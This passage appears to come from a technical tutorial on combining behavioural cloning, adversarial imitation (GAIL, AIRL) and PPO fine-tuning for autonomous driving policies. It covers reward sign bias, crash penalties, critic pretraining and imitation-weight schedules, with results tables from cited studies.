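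With $\log D$, a poor driver at $D = 0.1$ loses about 104 points over the next sixty steps if it keeps driving, but only 2.30 if it crashes immediately. An always-positive reward at least discourages crashes, because a crash ends the agent's chance to collect more reward. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that good results with such a reward are hard to interpret, since the agent may be responding to the reward's sign and not to anything the discriminator has learned.

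The formula in the last column can give positive or negative rewards. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared the formulas theoretically, assuming a perfect discriminator. With the always-positive reward, an agent earns more by alternating expert and non-expert actions forever than by finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and all the driving agents described so far use higher values. With the last formula, neither looping nor quitting early earns more than following the expert. This formula also performed best in small grid worlds where an episode could end the wrong way, for example by touching lava.

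However, Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner. The average reward is then negative, so the learner can again get a higher total reward by ending the drive early. The two findings are compatible because the proof assumes that the learner can take the expert's actions, and a new learner cannot. A cloned policy starts closer to the expert and should have less of this problem, although neither paper tested that.

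One remedy is to learn a value for the state after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues add a flag to the discriminator's input that marks the episode as over, so the discriminator can learn whether ending is typical of the expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara object that this may not separate good endings from bad ones. A car's episode can end in arrival or a crash, so it is safer to give each its own explicit reward.

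### AIRL: a reward that can be reused

If GAIL succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Every action then earns the same reward, 0.69, which is no use to a later training stage. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a variant designed to produce a reward that is still usable after training. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes this reward as generalising better than GAIL's when the environment's dynamics change.

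AIRL uses the formula in the last column of the table, but restricts the form of the discriminator. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on industrial control, writes it as

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is the learned reward and $\pi$ is the current policy. Substituting this into $\log D - \log(1-D)$ gives $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose $e^{f}$ is 0.8 for braking behind the van and the policy brakes 20% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.8 and braking earns 1.39. Once the policy brakes 80% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 and braking earns 0, but $f$ has not changed. An engineer could in principle freeze $f$ and use it as the reward in a later PPO stage.

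AIRL still has the sign problem. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) modifies AIRL for a model of human drivers, partly because the original reward is negative on average. The learned reward also reflects gaps in the demonstrations, which rarely include crashes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which trains AIRL with PPO on a highway task, therefore adds an explicit reward of −50 for a collision.

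### Starting GAIL from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy but gave no results. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) tried it in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*. They tested it on Car Racing, a simple game in which the agent sees the track from above and has to keep the car on it, using 20 drives by an agent trained with PPO as demonstrations. They also used five simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, and trained each method three times. For a fairer comparison, they trained the discriminator on the clone's driving before GAIL began.

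| Method | Car Racing | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −75 | 15 | −3 |
| Cloning | 695 | 1,776 | 789 |
| GAIL from scratch | 420 | 3,036 | 6,718 |
| Cloning, then GAIL | 595 | 14 | 712 |
| Both losses together | 733 | 3,554 | 6,800 |
| Expert | 740 | 3,593 | 6,513 |

In Car Racing, the clone started well but lost about 100 points under GAIL. The scores after GAIL varied by 263 points either way, so this drop alone is weak evidence. The Hopper result is much clearer, because GAIL reduced a half-competent clone to the level of random actions. In a grid-world task, performance fell to zero after the cloning stage and never recovered. On the three robots not shown in the table, the warm start did no better than GAIL from scratch.

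The researchers blame noisy rewards from the discriminator in Car Racing. As more general explanations, they suggest that pretrained networks can generalise worse and that their clone had learned from only 70% of the demonstrations. The critic may also have contributed. The paper describes preparing the discriminator, but not the critic, before GAIL, and in the robot tasks the critic shared its hidden layers with the policy. Large early errors in the critic's predictions could have overwritten what the policy had learned from cloning.

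Their alternative trains on both losses from the start and gradually removes the cloning part:

$$L_t = \alpha_t L_{\mathrm{BC}} + (1-\alpha_t)L_{\mathrm{GAIL}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 0.933^{\,t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of training rounds. The cloning weight halves every ten rounds, so it is 50% after ten, about 3% after fifty and 0.1% after a hundred. The researchers set this half-life to half the number of passes through the data that cloning alone needed to converge. While the discriminator is still unreliable, the cloning loss keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's actions.

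In Car Racing, the combined method needed at most a tenth as much simulated driving as GAIL. In the robot tests with a single demonstration, a high fixed cloning weight sped up learning but lowered the final score, while the shrinking weight gave fast learning and the best final score. Not all of the gain over cloning came from the discriminator, since mixing the cloning loss equally with rewards from an untrained discriminator also beat cloning alone on the robot tasks. Jena, Liu and Sycara think these random rewards kept the policy from becoming overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

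### GAIL in CARLA

Couto and Antonelo tried the same combination on a harder driving task. They compared it with GAIL alone on a 100-metre route with one turn and a 2.5-kilometre route with four turns. A rule-based controller drove each route ten times, providing 5 minutes of demonstrations for the short route and 30 minutes for the long one. The score was the number of closely spaced route points the car passed before its first mistake.

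On the short route, cloning alone scored 78.3 out of 80, which left GAIL almost no room to improve. On the long route, cloning scored about 174 out of 760 and averaged no more than one turn. Both GAIL versions eventually completed the long route without a mistake, and the version with the cloning loss did so much earlier. While the policies were still choosing actions at random around their predicted best, the average score levelled off between 500 and 700 after 1.5 million steps, or about 42 hours of driving at ten steps a second.

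Scores on the long route also fell suddenly during training. The car would learn a turn and then fail at it some rounds later, losing all the distance beyond it. Couto and Antonelo attribute this to the random actions. They had fixed the amount of randomness in advance because, when it was allowed to vary, too much disturbed the turns and too little left the car unable to explore them.

These results show that GAIL can correct drift that causes a clone trained on the same recordings to fail. However, training and testing used the same route, and each method had only two runs on the long route. Neither version of GAIL started from a finished clone, so the experiment supports mixing in a cloning loss but does not test a separate cloning stage.

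### Adding penalties for crashes

Because the discriminator treats a crash as merely unusual, reward augmentation adds an explicit penalty for events that engineers already know are bad. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied it to models of human drivers trained on recordings from a Los Angeles highway:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} R & \text{for a collision} \\ R & \text{for being at least 0.1 m off the road} \\ R/2 & \text{for braking at 3 m/s}^2 \text{ or harder} \end{cases}$$

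If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. In a smoother version, the penalties start earlier, with the off-road penalty growing from half a metre before the edge and the braking penalty starting at 2 m/s². With the penalties, the simulated drivers collided, left the road and braked hard less often. They also stayed closer to the recorded human paths over 20 seconds. Human drivers seldom collide, leave the road or brake hard, so in this case the penalties and the demonstrations encouraged the same behaviour.

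A penalty discourages an event but cannot rule it out. When Chen, Ji and colleagues tested reward-augmented GAIL on recordings from German highways, the cars spent 17.4% of the time off the road and 4.9% of them collided. In their own design, GAIL sets only the parameters of a rule-based driver, such as its following distance, and the rules control steering and braking. Those cars never left the road, and 2.3% collided. With standard settings, the same kind of rule-based driver had a lower collision rate of 1.3% but drove less like people.

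*SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) limits the policy's choices in another way. Its network picks a target speed and a time to reach it, and a safety check removes options predicted to hit another car. Hard braking is always available. The method was tested in a roundabout with recorded traffic, where the car controlled only its speed. On vehicles kept out of training, cloning got through without a collision 40% of the time, GAIL 52% and SHAIL 64%. Without the safety check, SHAIL's success rate fell to 40%, so the check accounted for its improvement over GAIL. Even with the check, more than a third of the drives ended in a collision.

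### Resembling people or avoiding collisions

Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety for traffic*, measured both goals in the same experiment. The experiment also took place in a roundabout, with the car controlling only its speed along a set path. They tested each policy on 128 new 15-second scenarios, with other cars either replaying recorded movements or reacting to the learner. The policies in the first six rows of the table trained only on replayed traffic or recordings.

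| Training method | Distance from human driver at 15 s (m) | Collisions, replayed traffic (%) | Collisions, reactive traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 13.2 | 86 | 82 |
| GAIL | 4.7 | 40 | 78 |
| GAIL with shrinking cloning loss | 6.4 | 62 | 63 |
| GAIL plus task reward | 6.1 | 32 | 77 |
| PPO with task reward | 8.1 | 17 | 40 |
| MOPPO | 4.6 | 28 | 66 |
| PPO, trained on both kinds of traffic | 6.4 | 17 | 21 |
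| MOPPO, trained on both kinds of traffic | 4.7 | 10 | 32 |

The collision rates are high partly because replayed cars cannot brake and some of them hit the learner from behind, but comparing the methods is still informative. GAIL matched the human drivers much more closely than PPO did, but collided more than twice as often in replayed traffic. Adding the two rewards together reduced GAIL's collisions from 40% to 32% but made its driving less humanlike over 15 seconds.

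MOPPO, the researchers' own method, collects separate drives, trains a separate critic and calculates a separate PPO update for each of the two rewards. Where the updates conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. This helped, but the biggest improvement came from training on both kinds of traffic. MOPPO's final collision rate of 10% is about 13 collisions in 128 scenarios, compared with 22 for PPO, a difference that could be chance. In reactive traffic, PPO without an imitation reward did best.

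The shrinking cloning loss helped GAIL in Car Racing and CARLA, but here it raised collisions in replayed traffic from 40% to 62%. The quality of the clone may explain this. The Car Racing clone was nearly as good as the expert, whereas cloning alone crashed in 86% of these scenarios. If so, a cloning loss should carry less weight when the clone drives badly.

### Signs of failure and usual repairs

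The most common warning sign is a discriminator that separates the learner from the expert too easily. If its output is 0.01 for one action and 0.02 for another, the rewards are about 0.01 and 0.02. Many PPO programs rescale advantages to a standard size, which can turn such tiny and mostly random differences into full-sized updates. Engineers have several repairs:

- **Label smoothing** trains the discriminator towards targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. This tends to keep the reward between 0.11 and 2.30.
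- **A gradient penalty** discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply with small changes in its input. The usual form adds $(\lVert \nabla D \rVert - 1)^2$ to its loss. Moving the car ten centimetres then can't take the score from one extreme to the other.
- **A slower discriminator** has a lower learning rate or fewer updates per round, which gives the policy time to catch up.

Slowing the discriminator is not always right. Couto and Antonelo, like Bhattacharyya and colleagues, used a Wasserstein loss, which trains the discriminator to widen the gap between its average scores for expert and learner. This gap remains informative even when the two are easy to tell apart, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues could train the discriminator for 40 passes in each round. They also added a gradient penalty, and they kept data from the last three rounds so that the discriminator did not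 adapt only to the newest policy. Finally, they shifted the rewards to an average of zero so that the agent no longer earned a reward just for staying alive.

Returns that rise and fall repeatedly are another sign. The last version of a policy may not be the best, as when the agent in CARLA forgot turns it had already learned. Saving versions regularly and testing each manoeuvre in closed loop protects against keeping a worse one.

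A discriminator's reliance on irrelevant detail is harder to notice. Koeberle and colleagues warn that the discriminator ignores cause and effect and may use the wrong features. In Couto and Antonelo's experiment, the expert was a controller with no randomness, while the learner's steering had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. A discriminator could have told them apart by that noise alone. Scoring a few staged examples is a simple check. If a near miss beside the van scores higher than a harmless wobble, the discriminator has learned the wrong cue.

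Mixed driving styles cause a related problem. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), GAIL cannot properly handle demonstrations that show several distinct ways of doing the same thing. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' tests on a simulated oval track, plain GAIL kept to an individual driver's style for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards an average one. A version that first inferred the style from a short stretch of that driver's behaviour stayed accurate for longer.

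### How common adversarial imitation is now

Driving researchers still use GAIL and AIRL, but mostly to model people. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) used AIRL with PPO to infer what drivers seem to value when following another car. The other recent driving papers described above use AIRL to predict what drivers will do or explain their decisions. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), describes GAIL as an established way to simulate traffic but says scaling it to many interacting cars is still difficult. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that few studies systematically compare cloning and adversarial imitation under controlled conditions.

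Researchers trying to improve a cloned driver seem to write the reward themselves more often than they use an adversarial one, though nobody appears to have counted. Some use a rule-based reward like CIRL's, and others use a distance-based one, which gives points for staying close to a recorded path. Written rewards have the advantage of staying fixed during training, and engineers can inspect them. They also need no second network whose errors could damage the clone.

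## Switching to PPO without losing the cloned behaviour

A cloned policy often gets worse in its first reinforcement-learning updates, before it has learned anything useful from the reward. Ramrakhya and colleagues saw this when they started PPO on a house-searching robot with cloned weights and a new critic. The robot's success rate began to fall immediately and recovered later, but after 300 million steps it was only 1.6 percentage points above the clone's.

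Reinforcement learning can quickly damage cloned behaviour. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, used SAC with a new critic to fine-tune a simulated robot arm that could already stack one cube on another. After 100 updates, the arm still picked up the cube but missed the target. After 200, it struggled to pick the cube up.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish "unlearning", an early drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", damage that further training can hardly repair. Which one happens depends partly on the reward. A robot arm rewarded only for finishing a stack has nothing to learn from once it stops finishing stacks. A driving policy rewarded for progress at every step still gets a learning signal after its performance drops, so it can recover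 more easily.

The experiments on this drop and its remedies used robots, simple games and language-model agents. None involved driving, so the mechanisms probably apply to cars better than the numbers do.

### How an untrained critic discourages good driving

Cloning produces a policy but no critic. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every step of a 100-step drive and always finishes. The discount factor is 0.99, the new critic predicts zero everywhere, and the algorithm uses the full discounted return as the advantage. The action at step $t$ then scores

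$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1-0.99^{\,100-t}}{1-0.99}$$

This gives 63.4 at step 0 and 9.6 at step 90. The two actions differ only in how much of the drive was left.

Most PPO programs then normalise the advantages by subtracting their average, here 37.2, and dividing by their standard deviation, here 18.1. The first action's advantage becomes +1.45, and the advantage at step 90 becomes −1.53. Every action from step 54 onwards has a negative advantage, so PPO makes it less likely, however good it was. In the earlier example of the parked van, the car draws level with the van at about step 60. PPO would therefore make the clone's way of passing the van less likely, even though the pass succeeded.

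A trained critic would have predicted 63.4 at step 0 and 9.6 at step 90, so both advantages would have been zero and the policy would not have changed.

The usual advantage formula with $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the problem by giving less weight to distant rewards, but the last 30 actions still have below-average advantages. Switching off normalisation does not solve it either. Every advantage in the example would then be positive, and PPO would reinforce whatever the car did, including random twitches of the wheel. Ramrakhya and colleagues did not normalise, and their robot still got worse. A real critic with random weights also predicts different wrong values in different situations, which adds further error.

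PPO's clipping slows the loss of cloned behaviour but doesn't prevent it. If the same wrong signal lasts for ten rounds and each round cuts an action's probability by 20%, about 11% of the original probability remains.

A curriculum with a GAIL stage already has a critic when PPO begins, but that critic predicts the discriminator's reward. If that reward was 0.69 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the critic may have learned to predict a discounted total of 69. If the new task reward is 0.1 per step, the temporal-difference error after an ordinary step is $0.1 + 0.99 \times 69 - 69 = -0.59$. Advantage normalisation can remove an error that is the same in every state, but not one that differs between an empty road and a parked van. The critic therefore needs retraining whenever the reward changes.

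### Other reasons for the drop

With too much exploration noise, the car drives badly before PPO has changed any weights. A clone trained on squared error learns the mean of its action distribution but not the standard deviation, so the PPO program supplies one. Many programs start it at 1. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and the clone's mean command is 0, or straight ahead, 32% of the sampled commands then reach full lock.

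PPO can lose the cloned behaviour if its learning rate is too high. Ramrakhya and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for cloning. They then tried three rates for PPO without first preparing the critic, and the lowest, 0.000015, worked best.

**A reward that conflicts with the demonstrations.** CIRL's reward penalised crossing the centre line to pass a van far more than waiting behind it indefinitely. Under such a reward, abandoning the pass is optimal, and a better critic would only make PPO abandon it sooner. A simple check before switching to PPO is to calculate the reward for some of the expert's drives and for a car that never moves. If the stationary car scores higher, the reward needs fixing first.

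PPO trains only on recent driving, so the car can lose cloned behaviour in situations it now rarely meets. If few recent drives include a parked van, updates made for other situations can change what the network does beside one, and there is little new data to correct the change. Zhou and colleagues found a related effect in pretrained critics. When fine-tuning used only new experience, the critic's errors stayed small on that experience but grew on the old data.

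Keeping the old situations in training can solve this last problem, though more accurate advantages do not. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, met this problem with humanoid robots that had learned to walk from human motion data. They wanted the robots to follow speeds and directions missing from that data without losing the human gait, so during reinforcement learning they trained them on two tasks together, following arbitrary commands and tracking the recorded motions. A driving curriculum could similarly reserve a share of its starting points for parked vans and other rare situations.

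### Training the critic before the policy

The most direct remedy is to give the critic time to learn what the clone's driving is worth. Ramrakhya and colleagues did this in two phases in PIRLNav:

1. **Train the critic alone.** The cloned policy searches houses with its weights frozen, and the critic learns to predict the resulting rewards. The critic's last layer starts close to zero. The robot samples its actions at random from the policy's distribution, as it will during PPO, instead of always taking the most likely one. This phase lasts until the critic's error stops falling, which took 8 million steps.
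2. **Bring in the policy gradually.** Over the next 4 million steps, the policy's learning rate rises from zero to 0.000015, while the critic's falls from 0.00025 to the same value. Both then stay there. The layers that process camera images remain frozen throughout.

If the policy and critic share layers, training the critic through them also changes the policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues froze the shared layers in the first phase and trained them at the lower of the two learning rates in the second.

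They tested the parts separately, starting from a clone trained on 20,000 demonstrations:

| Training after cloning | Success in new houses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0 |
| PPO immediately | 53.6 |
| Critic first, then PPO | 56.7 |
| Critic first, policy's rate raised gradually | 58.2 |
| Critic first, critic's rate lowered gradually | 59.4 |
| Full procedure | 61.9 |

Training the critic first accounted for about three points of the gain, and the gradual change in learning rates for another five. The full procedure also removed most of the early drop. For comparison, the researchers tried starting the critic at zero and adding a penalty, reduced over time, for moving the policy away from the clone. This reached 59.7%. The penalty slows the damage from a bad critic but does not improve the critic.

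Eight million steps would be 222 hours of driving at ten steps a second, whereas CIRL's entire reinforcement-learning stage took only 300,000. For a smaller project, the useful part of the recipe is the stopping rule, which is to wait until the critic's error levels off.

Ramrakhya and colleagues argue that a critic trained on human demonstrations would become too optimistic, because it sees only successes. Yuan and colleagues tested a critic trained on demonstrations of robot-arm tasks, using a method designed for later fine-tuning, and found little benefit. Recordings of good drivers also lack failures such as collisions, so a critic trained only on them has no basis for predicting how bad one would be.

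The critic also has to estimate the value of the clone's driving, which may be worse than the expert's, especially if the expert had privileged information. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) addresses this mismatch outside driving. It clones the demonstrator into a policy that sees only what the learner will see, freezes that policy, and trains the critic on new rollouts from it.

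### Pretraining both networks

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, turned the critic's preparation into a separate supervised stage. They first clone the policy, then let it run in the simulator and record the discounted return $G_t$ that follows each situation. The critic learns to predict those returns by minimising

$$\big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

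PPO starts only afterwards, with both networks ready.

An artificial time limit can distort these returns. If the simulator stops a drive after 100 steps, a situation at step 99 appears almost worthless, even though the car could have continued. Kernbach and colleagues therefore run the recorded drives for longer. To keep the missing part of any return below $\tau$, when no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the number of extra steps is

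$$\frac{\ln\!\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 1, this comes to about 458 extra steps, or 46 seconds of driving.

They tested the method on 15 simulated robot tasks. The demonstrator reached only 65% of the target score, so PPO had room to improve on it. The results are the total number of simulator steps needed to reach the target, including demonstrations and the critic's training data. Four of the tasks show how much they varied:

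| Task | PPO from scratch | Policy pretrained | PIRLNav's method | Both pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 588,000 | 87,000 | 89,000 | 30,900 |
| Walker | Not reached | 190,600 | 68,600 | 56,100 |
| Reacher | 272,000 | 196,800 | 36,800 | 58,700 |
| Humanoid | Not reached | 52,100 | 88,100 | 53,100 |

Pretraining both networks took 30.9% fewer steps on average than pretraining the policy alone, and 20.5% fewer than PIRLNav's method. PPO from scratch reached the target within a million steps on six of the 15 tasks, and on those six, pretraining both networks took 86.1% fewer steps.

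The critic may not account for all of the reduction in steps. Running the recorded drives for longer reduced the number of steps by 10.4%, and freezing the main body of the policy network during PPO, so that only a final part learns, reduced it by 22.1%.

Pretraining the critic did not help on three of the 15 tasks. Two of these involved humanoid robots, whose observations contain far more numbers than those in the other tasks. Kernbach and colleagues do not know whether that is the reason, but the question matters for driving because camera images contain even more numbers. *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) also found that pretraining both the actor and the critic worked best on legged robots, though pretraining either one usually helped.

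### Setting the noise and limiting each update

Before the critic's training begins, the clone should be tested to check that it drives acceptably with the noise PPO will use. Kernbach and colleagues fix the noise at $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, during pretraining. *ADEPT* (2026), a recipe for training a robot hand to insert objects, uses the same value while the critic trains alone. Couto and Antonelo had already settled on about 0.14 for steering in CARLA. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, noise this small almost never pushes a command to full lock.

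A smaller value would protect the cloned behaviour better but give PPO fewer alternatives to compare. The method from Wagenmaker and colleagues avoids part of this trade-off by widening the clone's choices only where demonstrations are scarce. They showed that the resulting policy can start out at least as good as an ordinary clone.

*ADEPT* also starts PPO cautiously. It trains only the critic for 20 rounds, then updates the policy with a hundredth of its earlier learning rate and a clipping range of 0.05 instead of 0.2. With the narrower range, ten rounds in a wrong direction would leave an action with about 60% of its original probability instead of 11%. The policy and critic share no layers at this stage, so the critic can adapt to the new reward without disturbing the policy.

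Yuan and colleagues went further and left the clone unchanged. A second, small network learns a correction, capped at a set size, which the robot adds to the clone's action. At first the robot almost never uses the correction, but the share of steps that include it rises steadily to 100%. Raising that share too quickly caused complete failure in one test, while raising it slowly only made training longer. The method achieved near-perfect success on most of their robot tasks, and it worked with PPO as well as SAC.

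For a car, such a limit would suit small faults, like passing a van slightly too close. It would be less suitable for a clone that waits behind the van when it should pull out, because a small correction would still leave the car in its lane.

Starting reinforcement learning closer to the difficult moment can also help. On a task where a robot arm turns a tap, ordinary fine-tuning never succeeded. When Yuan and colleagues let the clone carry out the first 120 steps and used reinforcement learning only for the rest, success reached 100%. In driving, the clone could approach the van, and the policy being trained with PPO could take over just before the pass.

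### Where warm-up helps less, or does harm

Yuan and colleagues also tried training the critic first while the cloned policy was frozen, but this warm-up made SAC unstable. SAC gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly and normally raises that bonus automatically while the policy is less random than a target. The frozen policy could not become more random, so the bonus kept growing. Because the bonus is part of what the critic has to predict, the critic's error exploded. Holding the bonus fixed during the warm-up and then letting it adjust failed in three of six runs, and holding it fixed throughout gave worse results than no warm-up.

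*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same runaway bonus on every robot task tested. PPO usually gives its randomness bonus a fixed weight, so this failure is mainly a risk for people who apply the PIRLNav procedure to SAC.

The same paper found that a separate training phase was unnecessary. It was enough to collect some of the clone's experience beforehand and train the critic on it alongside new data. However, that system kept the clone fixed and learned only a correction to it, which limits the harm an inaccurate critic can do.

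Zhou and colleagues' method, WSRL, also starts by collecting experience. It runs the existing policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then trains on that data and whatever it collects afterwards. In three simulated environments, results were worse or much more variable without this first phase. On a real robot arm inserting a peg, success rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts after 11 minutes of collecting data and 7 minutes of training. The real-arm experiment had no comparison run without the first phase, so it does not show how much that phase contributed.

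WSRL starts with a critic already trained on recorded rewards, but a behavioural clone doesn't come with a critic. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that WSRL did poorly on most of the simulated robot tasks without that critic. The paper's own method trains a new critic while the frozen policy collects experience. Without this phase, the method failed completely on the harder tasks, and a phase of 5,000 steps helped but was still too short.

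They also replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones during this phase, which helped when the policy's behaviour was narrow. The random actions matter more for SAC than for PPO, because SAC's critic has to estimate the value of actions the policy has not taken, while PPO's critic only estimates how well the current policy will do from each situation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that a very short warm-up can be enough. They gave a cloned robot-arm policy a new critic and trained the critic on recorded data for 10,000 steps, which was 0.5% of the training and took about 30 seconds. Later training could be unstable without the warm-up, but warm-ups as much as ten times longer made little difference.

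Li and colleagues let the new critic influence the policy during the warm-up instead of freezing the policy, and this improved later results, most clearly on harder tasks. An imitation loss still held the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the result may not contradict PIRLNav, though it seems to. Their main datasets also recorded rewards and contained many failed attempts, which driving logs rarely do. On a second set of tasks, where people had recorded only successes, the method usually did no better than keeping a critic from the earlier training.

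An imitation loss can prevent the initial drop in performance by itself. When Xiao and colleagues added a cloning term to SAC's policy update, the drop disappeared, but final performance could be lower because the policy explored less. Copying only the most recent 20,000 steps gave a faster start but a later collapse. A cloning term that helps in the first updates may therefore need to shrink afterwards, which mixing schedules address.

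### What to watch in the first updates

The critic's explained variance shows whether its predictions are better than a constant guess:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

In the 100-step example, a critic that predicts zero everywhere has an explained variance of 0, and a perfect one has 1. Random predictions usually give a negative value. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *EVPO* that, for tasks with a single reward at the end and no discounting, a critic makes the advantages less noisy when its explained variance is above zero and noisier when it is below. When they trained a language model with PPO on the puzzle game Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about 150 updates, and success was low and erratic. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand made learning faster and steadier.

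Their algorithm replaces the critic's estimate with the group average, as in GRPO, whenever the critic's explained variance is zero or below. That works when every attempt starts from the same point and receives a single reward at the end. With a reward at every step, averaging over whole drives would bring back the bias against late actions.

A high value can also mislead. In the 100-step example, a critic that had learned only the time remaining would score 1, even though its estimates would not distinguish a safe pass from a dangerous one. A better test is to compare only situations with similar time left, such as those just before the van.

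The policy's distance from the clone shows how much of the cloned behaviour has changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions of the same width $\sigma$ it is

$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{clone}})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.14$, moving the average steering command by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.06, and moving it by 0.14 gives a distance of 0.5. While the policy is frozen, the distance must be exactly zero. Any other value means that training the critic is altering the policy, probably through shared layers. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance on old data and on new experience. Measuring it on a fixed set of recorded situations that includes the rare manoeuvres would reveal changes to the policy in situations the car no longer encounters.

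The fair baseline for the collision rate is the clone driving with the same exploration noise. If the clone crashes in 5% of those drives, an equally safe policy would crash 11 or more times in 100 drives only about 1% of the time. Running the policy without noise as well shows whether the noise or the learning caused the extra crashes.

Together these measurements point to different repairs:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair |
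|---|---|---|
| More crashes before the policy's first update | Exploration noise | Lower the noise |
| Explained variance at or below zero | Untrained critic | Train the critic alone for longer |
| Explained variance positive, distance from the clone jumps | Updates too large | Lower the learning rate or clipping range |
| Reward rises, but the car stops passing vans | Reward disagrees with the demonstrations | Correct the reward |
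| Average steady, one rare manoeuvre gets worse | Forgetting | Start more drives in that situation |

No one has tested these as a set of rules for driving. A small dip alone is not a reason to stop, since Zhou and colleagues think some unlearning may be unavoidable, and their policies recovered from it quickly. Waiting is riskier when explained variance stays at or below zero, because each update then follows a poor signal. It is riskiest when the car no longer completes a manoeuvre at all, because PPO then has no successful attempts to reinforce. In either case it is better to stop, reload the cloned policy and fix the cause. The critic also needs retraining on the clone's driving before PPO restarts, because it will have learned to predict the damaged policy's results.

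## Choosing how much imitation to keep during reinforcement learning

A cloning loss can prevent the drop in performance that often follows the switch to PPO, but if it stays too strong, the policy can't improve on its demonstrator. A mixing schedule sets the weights of imitation and reward over the course of training. The simplest schedule drops imitation entirely after the cloning stage. Others keep its weight constant, reduce it over time or adjust it based on how well the car drives.

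### What the weight applies to

"Ten per cent imitation" can mean four different things, depending on where the imitation enters training.

It can be a share of the loss. *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) trains urban driving agents on

$$L = w\,L_{\mathrm{BC}} + (1-w)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$$

plus some terms that encourage exploration. A weight $w$ of 0.1 amounts to 10% only if both losses push on the network about equally hard. If the cloning gradient is 20 times as large as PPO's, the cloning loss supplies 69% of the combined push.

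Imitation can also be part of the reward, as when PPO trains on a weighted sum of a task reward and a GAIL reward. Suppose the discriminator gives every action on the approach to the parked van a 90% chance of being the expert's. With a GAIL reward of −ln(1 − 0.9), each step is worth about 2.3 points before weighting. If the GAIL reward has a weight of 0.1 and the task reward 0.9, sixty such steps add about 14 points, while a collision penalty of 100 still subtracts 90. Unlike the cloning loss, a reward also makes training depend on what an action leads to.

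A third option is to draw 10% of the training samples from demonstrations. This suits algorithms that reuse old data, such as SAC. PPO's updates depend on how likely its own recent policy was to take each action, so demonstrations can't be used as if they were the agent's own driving. PPO systems usually train on demonstrations with a separate loss instead.

Finally, the expert can take the controls in 10% of steps. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method, LOLS, that chooses at random between expert and learner at every step. With a 10% chance of choosing the expert and ten decisions a second, the learner would drive for two seconds without interruption only 12% of the time, so it would seldom experience the full result of its own mistakes.

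Weights from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), which models high-performance driving, lists a weight of 10 for the imitation loss, 0.1 for the share of imitation data in a batch, and 0.1 for a reward penalty on leaving the reference path.

### A hard switch

With a hard switch, the imitation weight is 1 until round $K$ and 0 afterwards. *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) trains a highway-driving network this way. The network first copies a baseline agent's driving, then trains with PPO in a simple simulator. CIRL switches the same way but uses DDPG.

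Switching completely from imitation to reinforcement learning leaves only the switching time to tune, and the second stage optimises the policy for the reward alone. However, if early reinforcement learning updates damage the behaviour learned by imitation, nothing restores it.

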